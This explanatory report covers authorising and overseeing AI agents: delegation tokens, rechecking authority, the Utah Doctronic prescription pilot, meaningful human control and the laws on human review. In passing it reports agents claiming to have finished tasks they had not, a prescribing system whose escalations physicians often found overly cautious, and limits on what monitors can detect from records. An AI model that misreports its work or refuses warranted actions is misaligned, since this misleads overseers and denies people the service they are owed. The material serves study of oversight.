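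South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, such as a folder or a database. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because it can list the resources. Task limits often need natural language, which a model may misread and an attacker may exploit. South and colleagues therefore recommend resource limits as the foundation. In their proposal, the person granting authority describes the limits in plain words, a language model turns them into formal rules, and the person checks the rules before they take effect. They leave open how accurate the translation would be and how well people would spot its mistakes.

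The method could also reduce disputes about ostensible authority, because a business that can read the $200 limit has little excuse for assuming the agent's authority goes further. It helps less with the retailer's own customers, who see the agent's messages but not the token.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) separates two records that a single delegation token tends to merge. The ownership record ties the agent to the person responsible for it, and the delegation record gives the agent certain permissions for a limited time. The separation is useful when a delegation ends, because the agent loses its right to act but someone must still answer for what it did before.

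Ramil and colleagues also record a fingerprint of the agent's model and its version number. A regulator that has approved version 2.1 could then detect that an agent has moved to version 3.0. A retailer that rents its model from a provider can't compute this fingerprint because it has no access to the model's parameters, so it has to trust the provider's version label.

### Checking authority when the agent acts

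A credential shows what the issuer allowed at the time of signing. By the time the agent acts, the policy may have changed, the grant may have been withdrawn or the job may be finished. Bucci and colleagues describe "ghost execution", in which valid credentials keep authorising work after its purpose has ended. For example, an agent might go on refunding customers for a product recall that closed in March, and every check of its token would succeed. They recommend that systems look up the current state of the authority before each action, and refuse the action if the lookup fails. The exceptions are cases such as emergency access, where someone has decided in advance that stopping would be worse than proceeding without the check.

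In Kurz and colleagues' model for a bank, an employee's approval covers one payment under a particular version of the bank's mandate, its policy, the software's configuration and the facts of the case. If any of these changes materially, the approval lapses and the employee must approve the payment again. The software checks everything again at the moment it commits to the payment.

Kurz and colleagues tested the idea on 144 invented sequences of events, such as one in which the bank withdraws its mandate after the payment has passed assessment. Under the model's rules, the software should have blocked the payment in 123 of them. The versions that rechecked the current state made no errors, while a version that relied on the earlier state released 23 of those 123 payments. The sequences were chosen to probe awkward timing, so this result does not estimate how often real banks make the mistake.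 It does show that software can release an unauthorised payment even after a careful assessment and a genuine approval.

Even with rechecking, the bank could withdraw the mandate a second after the software validly commits to a payment, while the instruction is still waiting in a queue. The grant should state whether withdrawal also stops actions that the system has committed to but not yet carried out.

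### What a credential cannot establish

None of these checks tests whether the issuer had the right to make the grant, so a $5,000 token from a manager who may approve only $500 would pass them. Kurz and colleagues likewise take the bank's mandate as given. In Utah, a statute determines who has that right. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the office cannot grant an agreement alone and has to work with the agency that regulates the industry. A Doctronic agreement signed only by the AI office would have been genuine but not binding. A company can check an issuer's right by linking each grant to the entry in its schedule of delegated powers that entitles the issuer to make it.

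A credential doesn't show whether the agent followed the issuer's instruction. Kurz and colleagues describe two payments with identical records of amount, time and outcome. In one, the software applied the priority the bank had authorised. In the other, that priority was garbled before it reached the software, which applied the garbled version. A reviewer can tell the payments apart only with a copy of the instruction in force at the time.

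A valid credential also doesn't prove that the person behind it can still intervene. Bucci and colleagues want systems to track whether that person can still redirect or revoke the agent, since people fall ill or become unreachable while their agents keep running. Their draft leaves open who would have the authority to decide that someone has lost this ability.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

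If a person must approve every action, an agent can work only as fast as that person reads. An issuer can instead approve a bounded plan once and let the agent choose its steps within it. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues tried this in a chemistry laboratory (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026), where an agent ran an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. The agent drafted the plan's limits, including the objective, the instrument method, the number of injections and the samples it could use. A researcher approved them once and separately switched on the agent's power to act. Software then checked every request before it reached the instrument.

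The researchers had prepared 28 small reactions to compare chemicals for making a dye. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Only one was an attempt to run an injection before the researcher had allowed it. The others involved practical conflicts, such as a full queue or a sample already waiting. The refusals are therefore good evidence that the agent and the instrument could share a laboratory in an orderly way, but they provide little evidence of how well the limits would hold if an agent tried to exceed them.

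The weak point was the plan, because the interface had no way to amend it after approval. About 20 minutes after approving it, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The change went directly into the campaign's record, bypassing the approval step. This was harmless here because the researcher was entitled to set the limit, but a limit that someone can edit outside the approval process constrains only the agent. Liu and colleagues also report that they never used the emergency stop during the physical campaign, and that the software does not assess whether an experiment is chemically dangerous.

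A limit can also change how an agent works. In simulations that reused the laboratory's data, the agent typically found the best reaction at about its seventh injection. When its budget covered all 28 samples, it worked through them in order and found the best reaction at the 21st. Liu and colleagues ran the 28-sample budget only once, so the result needs confirmation, but it suggests that a generous limit can make an agent less efficient even when nothing goes wrong.

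### Relaxing review as evidence builds up

An issuer can also begin by reviewing everything and reduce the review as the system proves itself. Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the system issues renewals by itself and physicians review all of them afterwards.
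- From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press reports give different thresholds. Fortune (2026) reports a review of the first 250 renewals in each medication category, then of a 10% sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* places the 10% sample in the second phase. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* matches the signed text.

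The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no pass mark. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Pilot* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. In the response, the department also said the system must show consistent safety before the second phase begins, but did not define consistent safety.

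After seven months the trial was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The system declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. It also noted that outside testers had found potential weaknesses under adversarial use and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

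The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. The physicians also work with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The Utah Department of Commerce set stricter terms for a second company, Legion, requiring more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of that, though the two trials may not count agreement in the same way. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 the state's trials also included the companies Nolla and August AI.

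Even a perfect first phase would reveal little about rare harms. If physicians find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual rule of thumb for 95% confidence (three divided by the number of cases). After 1,250 clean cases the figure falls to 0.24%, which is still 48 dangerous renewals in 20,000. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. In the third phase, a 5% sample would miss 19 out of 20 isolated errors, so the state would depend heavily on pharmacists and patients to report them.

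### What should trigger a fresh review

An expiry date guarantees that someone looks at the grant again. Doctronic's original 12 months ran out in October 2026, so the trial could continue past that point only if the state decided to extend it. Some events should reopen a grant before it expires:

- The model changes. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune its system to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. That may be good medicine, but the physicians' record of agreement belongs to the system as it was before the tuning.
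- The agent gets new tools or data. A refund agent that can also change delivery addresses could send a customer's goods to a stranger and then refund the order, which neither power allows alone.
- An incident or a near miss occurs. The issuer should suspend the affected permission until someone finds the cause, and should check whether other agents hold similar credentials.
- The owner leaves. Alerts may then go to a closed mailbox, and nobody may know how to revoke the agent's access. The grant should pause unless a successor accepts it.
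- The rules or limits change. If a change in the law affects the Utah agreement and the parties cannot agree on new terms, the agreement ends from the day the new law took effect.

A retailer whose model provider ships an update every month would find it impractical to repeat the whole approval each time. It could instead run the new version on several hundred past cases with known answers, look closely at those where the decision changed, and lower the total limit for the first week.

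## Must a person decide each case, or is control over the system enough?

Once authorised, the refund agent can settle thousands of cases that no person has looked at. If it wrongly refuses someone $40, the retailer can apologise and pay. Mistakes are harder to undo when a machine helps decide who gets an organ transplant or whom a weapon strikes, and many people think a person must make every such decision. Others think it is enough for people to control the system as a whole. The dispute began with a worry about blame.

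### The responsibility gap

The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does when it works as its manual describes. If it explodes without warning, the manufacturer may be responsible instead. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this division fails for machines that learn, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do, and it is wrong to hold people responsible for behaviour they cannot foresee. Society could give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

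Matthias applied the responsibility gap to legal liability as well as moral responsibility, but his claim about liability is weaker. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some forms of liability require little more than having caused the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The gap therefore mainly concerns blame and punishment.

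Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, and that using autonomous weapons is unethical because no one can fairly answer for the deaths they cause. Suppose such a weapon chooses to kill surrendering soldiers, which would be a war crime if a person did it. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, so they did not make this one. The commander ordered its use but could not predict what it would do. The machine did choose, but punishing it makes little sense.

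Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible, but think a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A general who does this has a strong reason to be careful about which weapons to use, and the victims have someone to confront. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person deserve it. If a general offered to go to prison for a subordinate's crime, a court would still want to punish the subordinate. Accepting responsibility in advance works better for other duties, such as explaining what happened, paying compensation or resigning.

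*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's description of the weapon as incoherent, because it says the weapon makes real decisions but cannot be responsible for them. The alternative is to treat the weapon's behaviour as the combined result of choices by programmers, officers and officials, which makes the responsibility gap look like a familiar problem of collective action. A bank can collapse after hundreds of employees each make a small, defensible choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility is harder to assign the more complex a system becomes. This reply is largely right, but machine learning adds a difficulty. Investigators of a bank collapse can ask each person why they acted as they did, but when software has learned its own rule from data, there is nobody to ask about that step.

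Another proposal is to penalise the machine itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents to ships. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In the paper's example, an AI agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A court could seize its funds. That would settle who pays, though not who is to blame. The approach suits ownerless agents better than the retailer's agent, because the retailer should not be able to avoid responsibility by blaming its software.

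Matthias now stresses the power of the owners. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### From a campaign slogan to a theory

If the gap exists because nobody controlled the act, the obvious remedy is to keep people in control. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapons. By 2014 the phrase had become central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025).

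The word "meaningful" excludes people who are in the loop but control very little, like the clerk who can only approve or reject refunds. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes operators who have little time and incomplete information, presented in a way that steers their choice. In the extreme case, a person presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Most governments could agree that this was not enough control, but Article 36's principle did not specify what would be enough.

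Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory. They borrowed from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who had asked when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza answered that the action must come from a way of deciding that responds to reasons, and that this way of deciding must be the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see every reason to step outside and help a stranger, but still be unable to do it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of how people decide, and turn these two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

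### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and would still do so if circumstances changed. For example, a weapon that holds fire because children are present must also detect children in other places and other light, and must change its behaviour if the commander's reasons change. The commander does not have to operate the weapon. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this condition with classic engineering theories of control, which focus on the causal link between a controller and a machine.

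Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for the system. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well because it relied on the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Suppose a ranger connects this program to a trap. She accepts that she will answer for whatever the trap catches, and she could have found the flaw by testing the program on a few more photographs. Tracing holds because a responsible person was in a position to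 understand the system, but tracking fails because the trap closes on any husky that walks through snow.

Tracing can fail even when a system tracks well. For example, a weapon might respond correctly to everything it meets on a particular mission. Its programmers might know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for using it but think it is more capable than it is. Then no one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so no one is in a position to keep it away from a mission it can't handle.

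Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is guilty for that reason. The theory also leaves open whose reasons a system should track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later suggested ranking reasons by how close they are to the action, with broader aims overriding immediate wishes when the two conflict. In their example, a driver takes manual control of her automated car, and the car takes it back when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. They accept that reasonable people will disagree about which broader aims a car should follow.

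### Pressing "approve"

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a hiring manager called Herbert, a character from an earlier paper on explainable AI. Herbert's company buys an accredited system that recommends which applicants to reject. It recommends rejecting April, and Herbert approves. He does not know that the system is biased against Black women, and it gives no reasons that he could inspect.

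Although Herbert is in the loop, tracking fails because the system is responding to April's race and sex, which the company would not accept as reasons for rejecting her. Herbert reasonably but wrongly believes that the system is fair, so he does not understand what he is approving. If nobody at the supplier understands it either, tracing fails as well. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, cannot explain it and did not express his own values in it. He merely passes on the system's decision, though April may well blame him.

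For example, a driverless shuttle might be unable to cope with cyclists, so its operator runs it in a separate lane that they cannot enter. An engineer who knows about the weakness has accepted responsibility for keeping the lane closed. No person approves any turn or stop, but the shuttle can still satisfy both conditions, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to achieve tracking by changing the surroundings as well as the machine.

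The same reasoning is more contentious for weapons. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep enough control even if nobody approves the individual attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this is possible in principle, but doubt that the procedures are enough in practice. A commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off in time, and the procedures do not ensure that the commander knows enough to judge these things well.

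### The case for a person in every grave decision

One can accept all of this and still object that a machine should not decide certain things about people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list the objection, which they attribute to the Holy See among others, that giving a machine control over life and death is wrong however advanced it is. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply with the same main title, answers that weapons already in wide use fail in the same way. A crew that fires a missile at a map reference 200 kilometres away doesn't consider the individuals there either. The reply works against an objection specific to robots in war, where soldiers rarely get a hearing from the enemy, but it has less force in a court or a benefits office, where people expect one.

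The need for discretion is a stronger argument for having a person decide. Kozlovski describes soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages. Their commanding officer could negotiate, punish them lightly or, in the extreme, have them executed. Justice, deterrence and reconciliation all matter, but together they do not determine one correct answer, and more information or computing power would not change that. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and thinks it is common. A program could assign a weight to each consideration and calculate a result, but the result would be more precise than the reasons justify. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people in such situations can commit themselves to one option and thereby give themselves a reason for it. If she is right, the officer's decision is a commitment of this kind, and it matters that whoever decides is able to make one.

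Mercy is the clearest example. An officer who spares the mutineers can still believe that they deserve the punishment and that the rule is right. The officer gives up the right to impose it. A program could follow a rule that reduces sentences in certain circumstances, but mutineers who met the conditions would then be entitled to the shorter sentence rather than shown mercy.

The person affected may also want a decision-maker who can answer them. If a manager had made the decision himself, April could ask him why he rejected her. He would have to give his reasons, listen to her reply and perhaps admit that he was wrong. Software can also produce an explanation, but Kozlovski notes that explanations of opaque models may be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its result. Software also has no reputation or conscience at stake if April shows that the explanation is false.

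All of these arguments depend on the person paying attention. A judge who spends 90 seconds on each case shows little respect or mercy. The arguments also do not always require a person to make the initial decision. April might get what she is owed by appealing to someone who has time to hear her and can hire her.

### The case against

Discretion lets people show mercy, but it also lets them act on prejudice. Two officers can treat identical mutineers differently, perhaps because of their mood or whose accent they like. Kozlovski notes that organisations adopt decision software partly to overcome human bias, inconsistency, error and lack of time. But software can also make the same mistake every time, and it can harm more people than a prejudiced manager, who harms the applicants he sees. Herbert's system would reject women like April at every company that uses it.

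A person is sometimes too slow to decide each case. When two aircraft come dangerously close, collision avoidance systems coordinate how they avoid each other, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the usual policy is for pilots to defer to these systems. Pilots can override them, but their responsibility is mostly to check before the flight that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. Waiting for a person can also do harm in less urgent cases, since a family may miss its rent while a benefit claim waits for an official.

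The most direct argument against requiring a person to decide each case is that a program may make fewer errors. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 6% of 10,000 valid disability claims and a program wrongly refuses 4%. Insisting on officials would then wrongly deny benefits to 200 more people. Anyone who defends human decisions on grounds of dignity has to justify that loss to those 200 people. The comparison is fair only if the program's errors are no more serious than the officials' and no harder to correct. If all 400 of the program's errors fell on people with the same rare condition, that would be a serious injustice despite the lower total.

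The best answer probably depends on the decision. A person adds little when the reasons point clearly one way, as when a published age limit settles a claim. When the outcome is grave and the reasons support more than one answer, an institution has good grounds to treat the decision as non-delegable, reserving it for people however capable the system is. Kozlovski mentions that systems could be built to detect such cases and pass them to a person, but warns that this could make the systems much less useful if the cases are common. This approach also leaves the system to decide which cases are hard.

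### Deciding the terms in advance

Recent work mostly develops the view that people can control a system without deciding each case. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, derives nine principles from research on weapons, automated driving and healthcare. Besides tracking and tracing, they include that designers should involve a broad range of stakeholders, make clear which tasks belong to the machine and which to its operator, and keep revising the system and its operators' training after deployment. Calvert also adds redundancy, which earlier theory lacked. For example, if the engineer responsible for the shuttle's closed lane falls ill, the shuttle should have another safeguard. Calvert reached the principles by comparing existing ideas, so they still need testing on working systems.

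AI agents create a difficulty that a shuttle does not, because each of their actions can be reasonable even when the overall pattern is not. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that manages email and meetings for the head of a research group. It declines one meeting because the slot is taken and another because the topic is minor. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares strongly about mentoring and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it.

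Baum and colleagues propose that the group leader write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. Like an authority grant, it states purposes, limits and escalation rules, but it also sets out values, such as the importance of mentoring, to guide the agent in cases the rules don't cover. Afterwards she reviews what the agent did over the whole period, identifies what she left out of the agenda and revises it.

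This leads Baum and colleagues to a new reply to the responsibility gap. The group leader must answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Answering means giving reasons, and she deserves blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse. If the software failed to follow a sound agenda, its provider must answer as well, and neither party's duty reduces the other's. The reply is persuasive because it gives the injured student someone to question without blaming anyone who doesn't deserve it, though it means that nobody will be to blame for some harms. The account is also limited to one person supervising agents, so it does not yet cover institutional principals such as the retailer or a government department.

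In *The Ineliminable Anchor* (October 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues argue that people or institutions must always keep the authority to set a system's goals and to revise them. An AI system may analyse the options for a new returns policy, for instance, but the retailer has to adopt it. They would automate execution and routine checks, and require a person's final signature only where the governing rules demand someone answerable, as in some medical and judicial decisions.

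As part of their argument, Li and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot always tell from a system's record alone whether the system kept to its goal. If two runs leave exactly the same record but the system kept to its goal in only one, the monitor must give the same verdict on both and will be wrong about one. They compare this to a bibliography, where references to a real paper and an invented one can look identical, and only a search of the literature can tell them apart.

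The proof shows that the missing information must come from outside the record, but software could supply it by searching a library catalogue. The claim about people rests on a separate premise, that these systems exist to serve human purposes and that someone with the standing to define those purposes must do so. This view of legitimate authority is reasonable, but the proof does not establish it.

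### Can anyone verify that an agent tracks reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". For the wolf program, a tester can paste a husky onto a snowy background and see whether the answer changes. A tester can check an agent in a similar way, by changing a reason and watching everything the agent does afterwards. The group leader could change one line of the agenda so that students take priority over journalists, replay a week of messages, and count the refusals again. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, it is probably not tracking that reason.

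Such a test covers only the reasons that someone thinks to vary. If the agent declined 18 of 30 requests from students and 4 of 30 from journalists, a tester would see the pattern only after sorting the requests by who sent them. The agent's own account is a poor substitute. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which some reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. A tester therefore needs evidence from other sources, such as the students.

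Reasons underdetermination creates a deeper problem. If good reasons support giving an organ to either of two patients, a tester has no correct answer to compare with the agent's choice. Testing for reasons that should never count is easier. A tester can change only an applicant's race and see whether the recommendation changes too. That can catch the fault in Herbert's system, but it does not show that the system weighs the legitimate reasons well.

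Passing a test today also does not guarantee good behaviour later. Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep to its goal indefinitely. They recommend checks during operation and offer a way to space them. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were, then a run of L steps is entirely correct with probability at least p^L. With p at 95%, a run of 13 steps is entirely correct at least 51% of the time. To keep that probability at 90% or above, an organisation could allow only two steps between checks. The formula depends on a good estimate of p, which each organisation has to measure for its own agent, and on a definition of a correct step. A correct step is hard to define for the secretary agent, because every refusal looked correct when the agent made it.

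Tracking can therefore be partly verified for agents that choose their own steps, and how much shortfall is acceptable depends on how much harm an error could do. Baum and colleagues argue that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents if the technology cannot yet support the oversight they describe. The retailer has less reason to wait, because a total limit of $5,000 caps what it can lose if its agent overlooks a reason. No such limit can cap the harm from a decision to fire on someone or to take a child away from its parents.

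## What does the law count as real human review?

Several laws give people extra protection when a machine alone makes an important decision about them, so lawmakers and regulators have had to say when a person has really taken part in it.

Suppose Lena asks a bank for a loan of €10,000. A credit agency's software gives her a score of 38 out of 100, and the bank normally refuses anyone below 45. A loan officer looks at the score, Lena's income and her rent. The officer knows what the score means, can approve the loan despite it and has about six minutes for each file. She refuses the loan, as she does for nearly everyone with a score that low. Neither she nor Lena knows that the agency has confused Lena with someone of the same name who defaulted on a debt. Whether the refusal counts as a human decision depends on which law applies.

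### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

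Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A bank therefore cannot escape the rule by paying someone to click "confirm", even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber in 2023, in a case described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Four drivers had lost their accounts after Uber's software flagged suspected fraud. In three of the cases, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The company had to prove that the review was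 real, which matters because drivers cannot see how Uber reviews their cases.

### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case much like Lena's. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

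The Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA's production of a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the bank's action counted as a decision, applicants could not use the rules on automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain the score, and the bank usually could not explain it either.

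The ruling still allows credit scoring, because an agency can rely on one of the three exceptions. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. A bank that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 seems to be covered, but it is less clear whether a bank that follows it in 70 is.

### Has EU reform changed Article 22?

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but as of early December 2026 the EU has not adopted them. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states agreed their position in October 2026, but negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. According to Turki, Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

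The dispute over Article 22 is mainly about when automation is "necessary" for a contract. A person can currently argue that it was unnecessary because a human could have decided just as effectively. The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would weaken that argument by stating that an organisation is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, whose study Turki describes, think the change would have strengthened Uber's case.

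EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected that the Commission's proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise among member states that appeared to drop this structural change. The change to "necessary" would make it easier for an organisation to justify having no reviewer, but would not lower the standard for a reviewer it claims to have.

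### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in that version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

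Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so Lena's score is a reason to treat the refusal as solely automated, but it is not conclusive.

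The Act also gave organisations more freedom to automate decisions. A British bank generally no longer needs one of the three EU exceptions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The bank must instead tell the applicant about the decision, let her comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May. According to Chambers' advice to employers, the ICO expects active and genuine involvement from someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A manager who reads a rejected application a week later therefore does not turn the original rejection into a human decision.

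The statutory wording leaves much to judgment. In a draft impact assessment published in May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. That power could end a dispute about loan officers, but a minister could use it to accept weak review as easily as to reject it.

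### California's three requirements

California wrote its test into regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and the National Law Review describes how a business can stay outside them by having a person involved. That person must:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output
- review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information
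- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A broader draft rule from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, 2024) also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. It would have covered Lena's score even if a careful loan officer made the decision. One critic objected, in a comment the CPPA published, that people have long relied on technology to inform their decisions and that the agency had no power to regulate human decisions for that reason. The final definition leaves such decisions out.

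According to Lowenstein Sandler, the agency's board approved the regulations in July 2025, and they were due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use this technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it.

### What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The three tests above depend on whether a person took part in a decision. The EU AI Act instead regulates the system, and its duties for high-risk uses apply whether or not a person approves each result. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies people loans as an example of a high-risk use.

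Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

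- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 requires the deployer, which is the bank in Lena's case, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An override button from the provider does not satisfy the bank's duty, because staff may need a manager's permission to use it. The bank can still organise its staff as it chooses, and Article 26 sets no maximum caseload. The 2026 amendments relaxed a general duty to make staff competent with AI, but the specific duties for high-risk systems remain (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

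The Act has a stricter rule for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. If a stadium could lawfully use such a system to find banned fans, one guard's confirmation would not be enough to eject someone. But EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate, so the people with the most to lose from a false match may not get a second check.

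None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a listed system already on the market before the 2027 date will be covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that buys its scoring software in 2026 and leaves it largely unchanged might therefore avoid the duties for years.

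### What each test demands of the reviewer

| | GDPR and 2018 guidelines | UK law and draft guidance | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Enough for genuine involvement | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Necessary competence and training |
| Information | All relevant data | No fixed list | The output and any other relevant information | The system's abilities and limits, and help in interpreting its output |
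| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but before the decision takes effect | No minimum | No minimum, but the deployer must provide necessary support |
| Independence | Not required | Not required | Not required | Two separate checks for some biometric matches |
| Power | Authority to change the decision | Authority to change the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | Ability to override, reverse or stop |

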